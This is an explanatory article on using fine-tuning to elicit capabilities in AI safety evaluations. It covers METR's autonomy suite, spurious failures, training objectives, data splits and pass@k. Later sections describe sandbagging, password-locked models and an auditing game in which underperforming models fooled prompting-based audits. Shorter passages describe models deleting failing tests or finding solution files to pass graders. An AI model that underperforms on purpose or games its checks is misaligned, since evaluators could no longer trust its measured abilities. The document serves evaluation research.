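# Fine-tuning as a way to elicit capabilities in AI evaluations, and why autonomy evaluations seldom use it

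## Capability evaluations and what fine-tuning adds to them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. A model that would never produce a working cyberattack unprompted may still be able to write one for a persistent enough user, and developers want to know this before they release the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities, similarly distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test a model's inclination to use its abilities for harm.

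Evaluators design these tests by working backwards from a harm. Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) to design such tests, described the method to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Her team starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, works out what the model would have to do in that story, and turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. The tasks lose some realism because evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes to test its ability.

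*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes such an evaluation in four steps. Suppose the worry is that a model writing software for a company might insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker in later. The evaluators choose a measure of harm (the number of backdoors), give the model programming problems in which its task is to insert some, get the best performance they can from it, and use the results to estimate how many backdoors might turn up in real use. This estimate is meant to be an upper limit on the damage the model would do, but it is too low if the model could have done better on the test than it did.

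### From a score to a decision

Companies attach consequences to these scores. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards are due. A tier decision places a model above or below that threshold and so determines which duties apply. In a talk on such policies, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, the speaker says that a developer setting a threshold has to ask which abilities it would not be prepared to handle safely today.

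The duties can be heavy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have each said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that the companies must therefore stop extremists both from misusing the models through the companies' own services and from stealing the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A company whose model scores low avoids these duties. Lawrence Chan of METR says that AI companies implicitly rely on low scores to justify the claim that their models are safe, as reported in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

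An autonomy suite is a set of multi-step tasks that test whether a model can work alone for long periods, including on AI research. The suite in an example protocol from METR (2024) includes repairing a faulty Linux server, which takes a skilled person about half an hour, and replicating a machine-learning paper, which takes about eight hours. At the top of the range, the model has to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a set of hijacked machines under one controller. METR puts the typical length of tasks at this level at 128 hours. In *Resources*, its overview of the suite, METR concedes that it has few tasks at the hard end and that they measure general engineering and research skill more than the steps of any particular attack.

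METR sorts the tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. The evaluators average the model's success rate within each level, add the averages up to get a total *L*, and convert that total into hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of METR's examples a model solves every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, half at level 3 and a tenth at level 4. That gives an *L* of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. (The term "time horizon" now usually means something slightly different: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%.)

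The evaluators then adjust the score for any further improvement others might get from the model, and compare the result with the thresholds. In 2024, METR suggested a deliberately cautious threshold of one hour. If a model's time horizon was shorter than that, METR thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% was unlikely, whether the developer kept the model, used it, released it or scaled it up fourfold.

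Because *L* is an exponent, small changes in success rates can change the horizon substantially. Suppose a model scores 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% on the four lowest levels and nothing above them. Its total is 2.8 and its horizon is under 50 minutes. Ten more percentage points on each of two levels would raise the total to 3 and the horizon to 64 minutes, which is above METR's threshold. The reason the model missed those points therefore matters a good deal.

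### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a working web browser and asks it to look something up. The model replies that, as a language model, it can't use the internet, and stops. It scores zero, and the evaluator has learned nothing about how good it is at research.

METR (2024) lists this failure in the elicitation guidelines for its protocol, as an example of what it calls a spurious failure. Spurious failures can change a score a great deal but have little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix removes them on practically every task. Other examples are a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions and an ethical refusal. METR contrasts these with real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, which have no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it reaches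 its token limit before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might hurt on others.

METR's rule of thumb for telling spurious failures from real ones is that an attentive person with no special expertise can spot a spurious failure in the model's behaviour and correct it, and that the same mistake recurs in the same direction. METR presented this as informed guesswork and had run no experiments to check whether failures can be separated this way.

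Elicitation is any effort to bring a model's measured performance closer to the best it can reach. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model could reach with more elicitation. Evaluators can't measure this gap directly because they don't know the best reachable score. They can only try more elicitation and see whether the score changes. METR suggests that evaluators judge whether they have done enough by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better on the same tasks.

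### Ways to raise a score

Prompting takes the fewest resources of the elicitation methods. The evaluator changes the model's input text, for instance by adding a line explaining that the model has a browser and how to use it.

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 with a basic scaffold that briefly described the model's situation and let it run commands and Python code, one action after another. More elaborate versions added file editing, web browsing and vision. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists tools, prompting and scaffolding among five kinds of improvement that a developer can make to a finished model.

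Evaluators can also allow more attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Whether pass@k is the right measure depends on the threat. A hacker can often try again and can see when an attack has worked, but someone following a recipe for a pathogen may be unable to tell whether it succeeded. The checklist in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends many attempts where they suit the threat, with coding as the example. METR tried a related method in its strongest scaffold. The model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the most promising.

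All of these leave the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further and so changes its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training pushes it towards those that score well. For the model that denies having a browser, a modest number of demonstrations in which the model opens the browser and does the task would probably be enough.

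Fine-tuning can also make a failure more informative. Barnes told Filan that she would feel much more reassured about a model's limits if it could not learn a skill clearly needed for the dangerous task, such as recognising when a strategy has stopped working, even after fine-tuning on examples of it. She added that such failures are rare. Models fine-tuned on a reasonably large set of examples mostly come to do about as well as people, so good evidence of an upper limit is scarce.

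### Three kinds of training under one name

People use "fine-tuning" loosely for almost any training that comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The term covers three different kinds of training, and an evaluator who has done one has not necessarily done the others.

General post-training is the developer's own training after pretraining, which teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. It can greatly improve performance on agent tasks. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold on 195 agent tasks. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR had spent only a day or two finding good prompts for the raw model, so the true difference may be smaller. As far as METR knew, nobody had trained these models on its test tasks, so the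 gain came from OpenAI's general work on the product.

Removing refusals has a narrower aim. Developers train their models to turn down harmful requests, so a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. Evaluators therefore like to use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safety measures, because either set alone can mislead. It also finds that companies rarely test both versions. A helpful-only model will attempt a dangerous task, but it has not been trained specifically to do it.

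Task-specific fine-tuning gives a model practice in the domain of an evaluation to raise its score on that evaluation. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on worked virology problems before a virology test, or on solved hacking exercises before a hacking test.

Redwood Research argues that a helpful-only model might not be enough, because training can only remove behaviour that appears during training. A general aversion to harm will appear across many tasks, so a developer who includes some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training will probably remove it. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance meant to make a model look safer than it is, could be much more selective. A model might underperform only on the few tests that matter most, and ordinary training would then have no chance to correct it. Task-specific fine-tuning could correct it, because it uses tasks close to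 those tests. Researchers study the problem with password-locked models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so that they know in advance what a good elicitation method should recover.

Redwood Research thinks that prompting a helpful-only model will probably be enough if a developer can show on other grounds that sandbagging is unlikely. Practical advice has also tended to give task-specific fine-tuning a minor role. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* lists training on similar tasks as a "bonus", after providing tools, allowing repeated attempts and fixing spurious failures.

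### Two purposes

The amount of elicitation an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluators want to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes two aims that call for similar techniques.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. A red team plays the attacker, and the evaluation is sound if the team is at least as capable as the real adversary. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try. No team can match the whole research community, though, and elicitation methods keep improving after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure on its own servers can rerun the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the scores rise.

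Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer can't take it back after release. Fine-tuning the model during the evaluation therefore imitates what an attacker would do. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's attempt to do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that inputs in deployment might unlock dangerous performance that the test inputs never brought out, without any attacker being involved. Evaluators train or prompt a stand-in model to behave as the original might at its worst. The number of contractors doesn't help them judge whether the stand-in is bad enough. That depends on whether the training signal penalises the model for holding back and whether training then stops it from doing so, which Redwood Research regards as a messy empirical question. This purpose can justify fine-tuning even a closed model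 that outsiders will never be able to fine-tune.

METR gives another reason for active elicitation. An outside evaluator may suspect that a company has adjusted its model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such cheating harder.

### An expectation from 2022

The idea that evaluators would fine-tune is about as old as the tests themselves. Steven Adler's *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) reviews company practice on task-specific versions of models. Adler previously led dangerous-capabilities testing at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's profile of him. A commenter on the post belonged to a team that was beginning to plan such tests in 2022. His first name is Daniel, and the details fit Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance division that year and co-authored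 *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, but the comment is not enough to confirm his identity.

He recalled telling his colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. They agreed that "of course we'll get there eventually", and that weaker techniques would be enough for now. Almost three years later, he was surprised and a bit sad to learn that task-specific fine-tuning was still not the norm. This is one man's memory of a conversation, and it is evidence of what one team expected rather than of a firm plan.

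Barnes told Filan that her team had no fine-tuning access when it tested GPT-4 before release, so it relied on weaker techniques, correcting by hand the faults it thought training would fix. The model was bad at using websites, so a person acted as the browser, describing pages and clicking buttons on request under fixed rules. When the model referred to text that wasn't there, the team corrected it and let it continue. GPT-4 still seemed very far from managing the dangerous tasks, because after each fix it ran into another problem, but Barnes said that the lack of fine-tuning had left the team "very limited".

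## How a fine-tuning elicitation run is carried out

An evaluator with fine-tuning access, which Barnes's team lacked, trains the model on one set of tasks and tests it on another. Whether the final score can be trusted depends in large part on what happens before training starts.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 hacking challenges, each with a program that checks the answer, and wants to know how many a model could solve after training.

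### Choosing whose effort to imitate

The evaluator first has to decide how much effort to put in, because the score will show what the model can do for someone who puts in about as much. Attackers differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of working practice at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an expert adversary for the gpt-oss test who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and could collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

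METR's elicitation guidelines set a lower target, the level of capability someone could reach with a moderate amount of extra work. They are meant to let the evaluator estimate that level without doing all of the work.

Evaluators should write these choices down in advance. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that there was too much training or too little. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering an evaluation beforehand and reporting it afterwards. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also treats such registration as best practice. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working on the model.

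### Choosing the checkpoint and removing refusals

Throughout training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. METR advises evaluators who have several versions to test them all and use the best, or to justify leaving some out, for instance with results on a relevant benchmark. Evaluators often start before the final version exists, as Wallace and colleagues did with a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. If the model improves between the test and the release, the score will understate the released model's abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers who tested only another version to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model.

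The model also needs enough general post-training to work as an agent. At a minimum, METR calls for basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal, and the fine-tuned model should not be noticeably worse at these than models of earlier generations. Task-specific fine-tuning comes later, as one way to fix the remaining failures.

The evaluator then trains the model not to refuse, either by supervised fine-tuning on answers that comply or by reinforcement learning that rewards compliance. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning and checked that the model kept its score on a general science benchmark. The check matters because this training can make the model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point to one OpenAI model whose version with safeguards outscored the version without safeguards on two chemical and biological tests.

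### Gathering and splitting the data

For supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator needs demonstrations. People can write them, another model can produce them, or the evaluator can run the model many times and keep its successful attempts. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score them, which the hacking challenges already provide.

Poor demonstrations can limit the result, no matter how many there are. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tried to unlock password-locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test required a few hundred. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the trained models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of what they could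 do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Demonstrations by skilled people may have a similar problem. Redwood Research worries that a model might do a task better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating a person, and that supervised fine-tuning may need more examples than the evaluators have.

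The evaluator next splits the tasks into sets with no overlap. The International Network suggests an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items for adjusting the elicitation, and an evaluation set of 20–30% for the final score. It says one of the most common and consequential mistakes is adjusting the elicitation on the same items that produce the reported score. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items matters more.

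The network had prompts and settings in mind, but a fine-tuning run also has to divide the tuning set into training tasks, used to update the weights, and development tasks, used to check whether the training is working. METR's guidelines likewise suggest keeping training tasks separate from the development set. For the 300 hacking challenges, a reasonable split might be 5 for exploration, 175 for training, 50 for development and 70 for the test. Challenges built around the same vulnerable program belong in the same set, because otherwise the model could learn the answer to one from another.

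Wallace and colleagues divided their hacking challenges partly by difficulty, training on the easier ones and keeping the professional ones for the final test. This split makes leakage less likely, but a low test score could then be due to training tasks that were too easy to teach what the test required.

### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answers more probable. If *x* is a task and *y* the demonstrated answer, training tries to maximise

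Σ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model would produce exactly *y* when given *x*, and Σ adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all the demonstrations. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm for a whole answer is itself a sum:

log π(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* and the model sees all the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. It would then reproduce the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.99, it would do so more than one time in three.

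In the hacking example, *y* is everything the model writes during a successful attack, including its commands. The target machine's output goes into the model's context, but the evaluator normally leaves it out of the sum because the model doesn't need to learn to write it.

### Learning from attempts

A common objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

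The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of the model's own answer *y* on task *x*, perhaps 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over the training tasks and the answers the model gives to them, so the first term is the expected reward. In the second term, π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from it:

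KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))]

The penalty is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. A high β helps to protect the model's general abilities, but it can stop the model from changing enough to reach its best performance. An evaluator who wants that best performance might therefore lower β or drop the penalty, and test separately for damage to general abilities.

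Neither term tells the model how to solve a task. It has to stumble on a solution before training can make that solution more likely. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, the chance that it sees any success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With *p* = 0.001 and *G* = 64, the chance of at least one success is about 6%. Out of 1,000 such tasks, about 60 would produce a success, and every attempt on the other 940 would earn zero. Many methods train the model by comparing attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal if all its attempts earn the same reward. A success rate of 1% raises the chance to 47%, and a rate of 10% makes a success nearly certain. Making more attempts also helps, but at *p* = 0.001 an even chance of a success takes about 700 attempts, which is expensive when each one takes hours.

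Greenblatt and colleagues ran into this problem with expert iteration, one of their methods. They had the model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the subject, because there were few correct solutions to train on.

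An evaluator can raise *p* by starting with easier tasks, giving partial credit or fine-tuning on demonstrations first. Greenblatt and colleagues found that scoring answers on a continuous scale sped up training somewhat without changing the overall results. Combining reinforcement learning with medium-quality demonstrations often reached high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

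### Adapters and access to weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Low-rank adapters are a cheaper alternative. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. The evaluator freezes a matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *B* might have 4,096 rows and only 16 columns, and *A* 16 rows and 4,096 columns, where 16 is the rank of the adapter. Their product has the same shape as *W*, but the two matrices together hold only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. The evaluator can later remove the adapter to get the original model back. A small adapter is often enough to change a behavior such as refusing, but it may be too small to store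 everything the model could learn from a large specialist dataset.

Outside evaluators often have access only to the provider's fine-tuning interface. They upload demonstrations, choose a few settings such as the number of passes through the data, and can send prompts to the trained model, but they do not receive its weights. Some interfaces also allow reinforcement learning with a user-supplied grader. The provider decides which models to offer and may screen the data for harmful content, which would exclude much of what a biology evaluator wants to use. An evaluator with the weights can choose the training method, train the model in a live terminal, and test every checkpoint.

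Outsiders who want to misuse a closed model face the same interface limits as evaluators, so an evaluation run through the interface may approximate fairly well what those outsiders could do. It would not show what someone who had stolen the weights could do.

### Training, stopping and testing

Before the main run, the evaluator measures the model's performance without fine-tuning and tries the procedure on a few tasks. AISI's checklist includes both a baseline and a pilot study. The baseline model should have the same tools and the same time and token limits as the fine-tuned one, or the evaluator won't know how much of any gain came from fine-tuning.

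During the run, the evaluator tests the model on the development set at regular intervals. The score usually rises at first and may later fall, as the model begins to memorise its training examples instead of learning from them. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that scored best, even if training continued after it. That checkpoint can come late in training. Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results from many passes through a small set of demonstrations, so an evaluator who stops after one or two passes may stop too soon.

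The final test uses the tasks that neither the model nor the evaluator has touched. Evaluators usually let the model try each task several times, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and *n* is at least as large as *k*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@10 comes to 76%. Putting the measured success rate of 10% into 1 − 0.9^10 gives only 65%. This shortcut is too low on average, because errors in the measured rate don't cancel out when the formula raises them to a power. The evaluator averages the estimates over all the tasks and states *k* with the result.

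Even a careful test has limited precision. If the trained model solves 40% of 70 challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 51%, so a gain of three or four challenges over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the failed runs

A model that still fails after training may have reached its limit, or the evaluator may have missed something simple. METR sorts failures into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs, and how evaluators should handle a failure depends on its type and on whether it occurs during development or in the final test.

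| Failure | Example | What fine-tuning should do | If it appears in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model does part of the job and suggests that someone else finish it | Remove it, as a small amount of training data should be enough | Fix it and rerun the task, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model loses track of information from earlier in the task | Try to remove it, though this may not work | Count it as a failure |
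| Tradeoff | The model gives up on an approach too soon | Teach it when to persist, without teaching it to persist in hopeless cases | Correct it like a spurious failure, or count it if the evaluators made a reasonable attempt to fix it in development |

In development, the evaluators find the most important causes of failure, try to fix them and run the tasks again. They stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either all other major types of failure or the five most important causes, as long as any remaining failures are of new kinds. METR expects fixes to expose further problems, so allowing new kinds of failure to remain keeps the work from continuing indefinitely.

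Fine-tuning is most useful for real failures and tradeoffs. A person can correct a spurious failure by hand, as Barnes's team did, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model could learn to keep track of a long task. Training the model on good examples tests this more directly.

Sorting the failures relies heavily on judgement, and a developer who wants a low score could label every failure real. To guard against this, METR has a third party check the transcripts. Every run that counts as a failure needs a written explanation. The reviewer also checks that the failure was new in the final test, that the evaluators had tried to fix it in development, or that they had already dealt with the five biggest causes. METR considers a drop in the score after evaluators exclude or repeat runs a sign that someone has gamed the evaluation.

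### How a run goes wrong

Contamination occurs when the model has seen the test answers. They may have been in its pretraining data, in the fine-tuning data or on a website the model can visit during the test. A model that would solve 40% of challenges without having seen any answers will score 52% if it has seen the answers to a fifth of them. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their hacking challenges, as well as pages that contained the answers.

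A model can also score points without solving the task. The International Network gives examples of models deleting failing tests or finding solution files left in the test environment, and it suggests using another language model to scan the transcripts for cheating. Reinforcement learning makes such loopholes more dangerous because it rewards whatever passes the grader, so a loophole the model found once by accident can become its usual method.

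METR warns evaluators not to dismiss a result as memorisation just because the score on one task is surprisingly high. Better evidence of memorisation is a long passage that matches a known solution word for word, or a high score from a model that shows little understanding of the task. If evaluators find that memorisation raised the score significantly, they should drop the task and recompute the weights of the others.

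Overfitting to the development set is harder to notice because it can happen without anyone seeing an answer. Suppose the evaluator saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 40%, and tests them all on the 50 development tasks. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 53% on average, purely by luck. Checkpoints from one run tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the inflation is usually smaller. The held-out test corrects this error as long as the evaluator uses it only once. METR regards a development score well above the test score as a warning, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, it recommends testing a less heavily adjusted version, because overfitting can also lower the test score.

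Training can damage abilities that the evaluator wasn't trying to change. For example, a model trained only on short hacking challenges may become worse at planning a long attack. Testing it on unrelated benchmarks before and after training will reveal some of this damage. The effects of a faulty installation can look similar. The International Network warns that compressed weights or a wrongly formatted prompt can weaken a model without obvious errors, particularly when evaluators host it themselves. It advises evaluators to compare an early result with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

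The remaining risk is too little training. If the development score is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A score that has stopped rising may also understate capability, because the learning rate may be wrong or the algorithm may not be working. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to work at all. METR also treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation.

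METR suggests checking the whole procedure on an older model such as GPT-4, or on a password-locked model, whose lock should not affect the final score. METR did not make the password-locked test a firm requirement, but it addresses the most worrying kind of error, which is making a model look safer than it is. Damage and weak training cause this error, whereas contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

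### Reporting the run

Readers can't judge the training from the words "custom fine-tuning", as Adler has pointed out. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to describe any fine-tuning they did for an evaluation, and a report earns full marks only if it describes the dataset. It also needs to state the time or token limits during the test, and either include results under other conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or explain why there are none. Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker, provided an independent third party sees those details and vouches for the work.

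Other recent guidance covers how to report the rest of the experiment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to explain how they divided their data and why. The International Network wants them to record the settings they tried and discarded, and AISI has its researchers share negative results so that others don't repeat the same work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets the broader aim of letting other evaluators replicate the work where feasible.

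This guidance is still new and covers fine-tuning unevenly. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, only recently released its draft practices for automated benchmarks for comment. The International Network's advice on elicitation mainly covers prompts and settings, and it leaves agent evaluations to other documents, including METR's 2024 protocol.

Under METR's guidelines, the evaluators finish by declaring that they don't expect another team to do much better and that their safety margin is large enough to cover further elicitation. Ideally, METR would then have a second team try to beat the score, and would later compare the projected performance with the model's actual performance.

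## Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it

Suppose that in the run on the 300 hacking challenges, the model solves 14 of the 70 test challenges (20%) before training and 32 (46%) afterwards. The transcripts show no cheating, and the gain is too large to be due to chance. The evaluator still can't tell from these numbers whether training brought out an existing ability to solve the extra challenges or taught the model how to solve them.

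Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, asking a model to answer like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might bring it out.

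The difference matters most when a company lets users change a model's prompt and build scaffolds around it, but not change its weights. If the model already had the hacking skill, a user may find a prompt that works as well as the training did. But the released version doesn't have the skill if the model only learned it during the evaluation, and in that case the score of 46% overstates the danger.

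An attacker who has the weights of an open-weight or stolen model can also fine-tune it, so the higher score is the relevant one whether fine-tuning uncovers the ability or teaches it. The distinction still affects how much the attacker needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with limited resources may be able to bring out an ability that is already present, while a missing ability is a higher and more predictable barrier. An attacker who needs five demonstrations is in a much better position than one who needs 175 challenges with working graders.

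The evaluator needs to know whether fine-tuning uncovered the ability or taught it only if the capability threshold lies between the model's scores before and after training, as a threshold of 30% would. The model would score below a 60% threshold and above a 15% threshold with or without training. Even when the threshold lies between the two scores, a cautious developer could use the higher one, but would then apply safeguards that the served model may not need.

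### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, whose full ability is known in advance, to test how much of that ability an evaluator could recover without the password.

The experiments mainly used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining the mistake in faulty code (3,726), and multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (15,439). They used 30% of each dataset for elicitation and 20% for testing, with runs repeated on three random seeds. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for code and mathematics.

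On the three tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions probably needed more because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a long one and is easier to memorise.

Training reached roughly the password score on every task except explaining faulty code. The hidden ability on that task had come from reinforcement learning, and imitating the reference explanations never matched it. Training on answers from the team's own strongest model closed the gap, but an evaluator would not normally have such answers. Correct demonstrations can therefore leave part of an ability hidden if the model doesn't imitate them well.

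The recovered ability also extended to problems outside the training data. The team trained models on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as a branch of mathematics, and tested them on the others. In mathematics this worked as well as training on all areas, while results on multiple-choice questions varied by subject. Training also carried over between code and mathematics in a model with both abilities hidden.

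The transfer was about as strong when each area had a different password, so the training seems to have taught the models to give good answers in general rather than undoing one lock at a time. This evidence is weaker because the locks were weaker. Models with several passwords did better than models with a single password when the prompt had no password, and worse when it had one, especially if the areas were hard to tell apart, as with easy and difficult mathematics problems.

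Results were less reliable when good demonstrations or early successes were scarce. Reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability to explain faulty code when the locked model's visible performance was good enough, but it failed when the locked model produced random text, because there were no successes to reinforce.

#### How far the result carries

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether these locks were easy to undo because the team had added them by a short round of fine-tuning at the end. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to strings of digits, with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired the lock later, but the number of demonstrations was still small.

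On two of the four tasks, training on a weak model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's accuracy, which suggests that some of the original locks were fragile. This gain was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main result, but it means that training can weaken a lock without showing the model how to do the task.

The hidden abilities were also probably easier to elicit than abilities a model picks up incidentally during pretraining, because the team had trained the models to perform them well. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate underperformance. The experiments don't show what happens when a model lacks an ability, since these models had already demonstrated theirs when given the password.

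### Testing elicitation blind

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding something, but an evaluator usually doesn't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which were underperforming, and on which tests. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, and Oak held back only on hacking challenges. The other three were ordinary models that weren't underperforming, although two had odd habits meant to look suspicious.

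The team first had 160 working hours and could not train the models. It relied mostly on prompting and reading transcripts, and it judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three ordinary models and wrongly cleared Cedar, calling it "the only model that should be deployed". After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it had judged two correctly.

The elicitation methods differed more than that score suggests:

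| Method | Cedar (held back widely) | Oak (held back on hacking) | Models with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some ordinary models | A gain of 8 points on hacking | Often gained as much as the underperforming models |
| Training on one demonstration of the same task | Rose above its password score on each task tested | Gained about 35 points on hacking, in a run after the game | Sometimes gained 10 points, and far more on tic-tac-toe |
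| Training on a demonstration of another task | Large gains, except when the demonstration was tic-tac-toe | Almost no gain | One gained 10 points |
| Training not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Prompting misled the team because ordinary models responded to it too. Even irrelevant text, such as a Bible verse, could raise a score. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use its trusted reference model, a smaller Llama model it knew to be ordinary, to decide how large a gain should count as suspicious.

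Training on one demonstration restored both underperforming models to full performance, but the team didn't have time to try this on hacking challenges during the game. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on hacking, and wrongly became less suspicious of the model. Training had transferred easily between passwords for Greenblatt and colleagues, but they trained their models on areas where the models were also holding back. Oak performed normally on the tasks the team used, so the training had no deliberate underperformance to correct.

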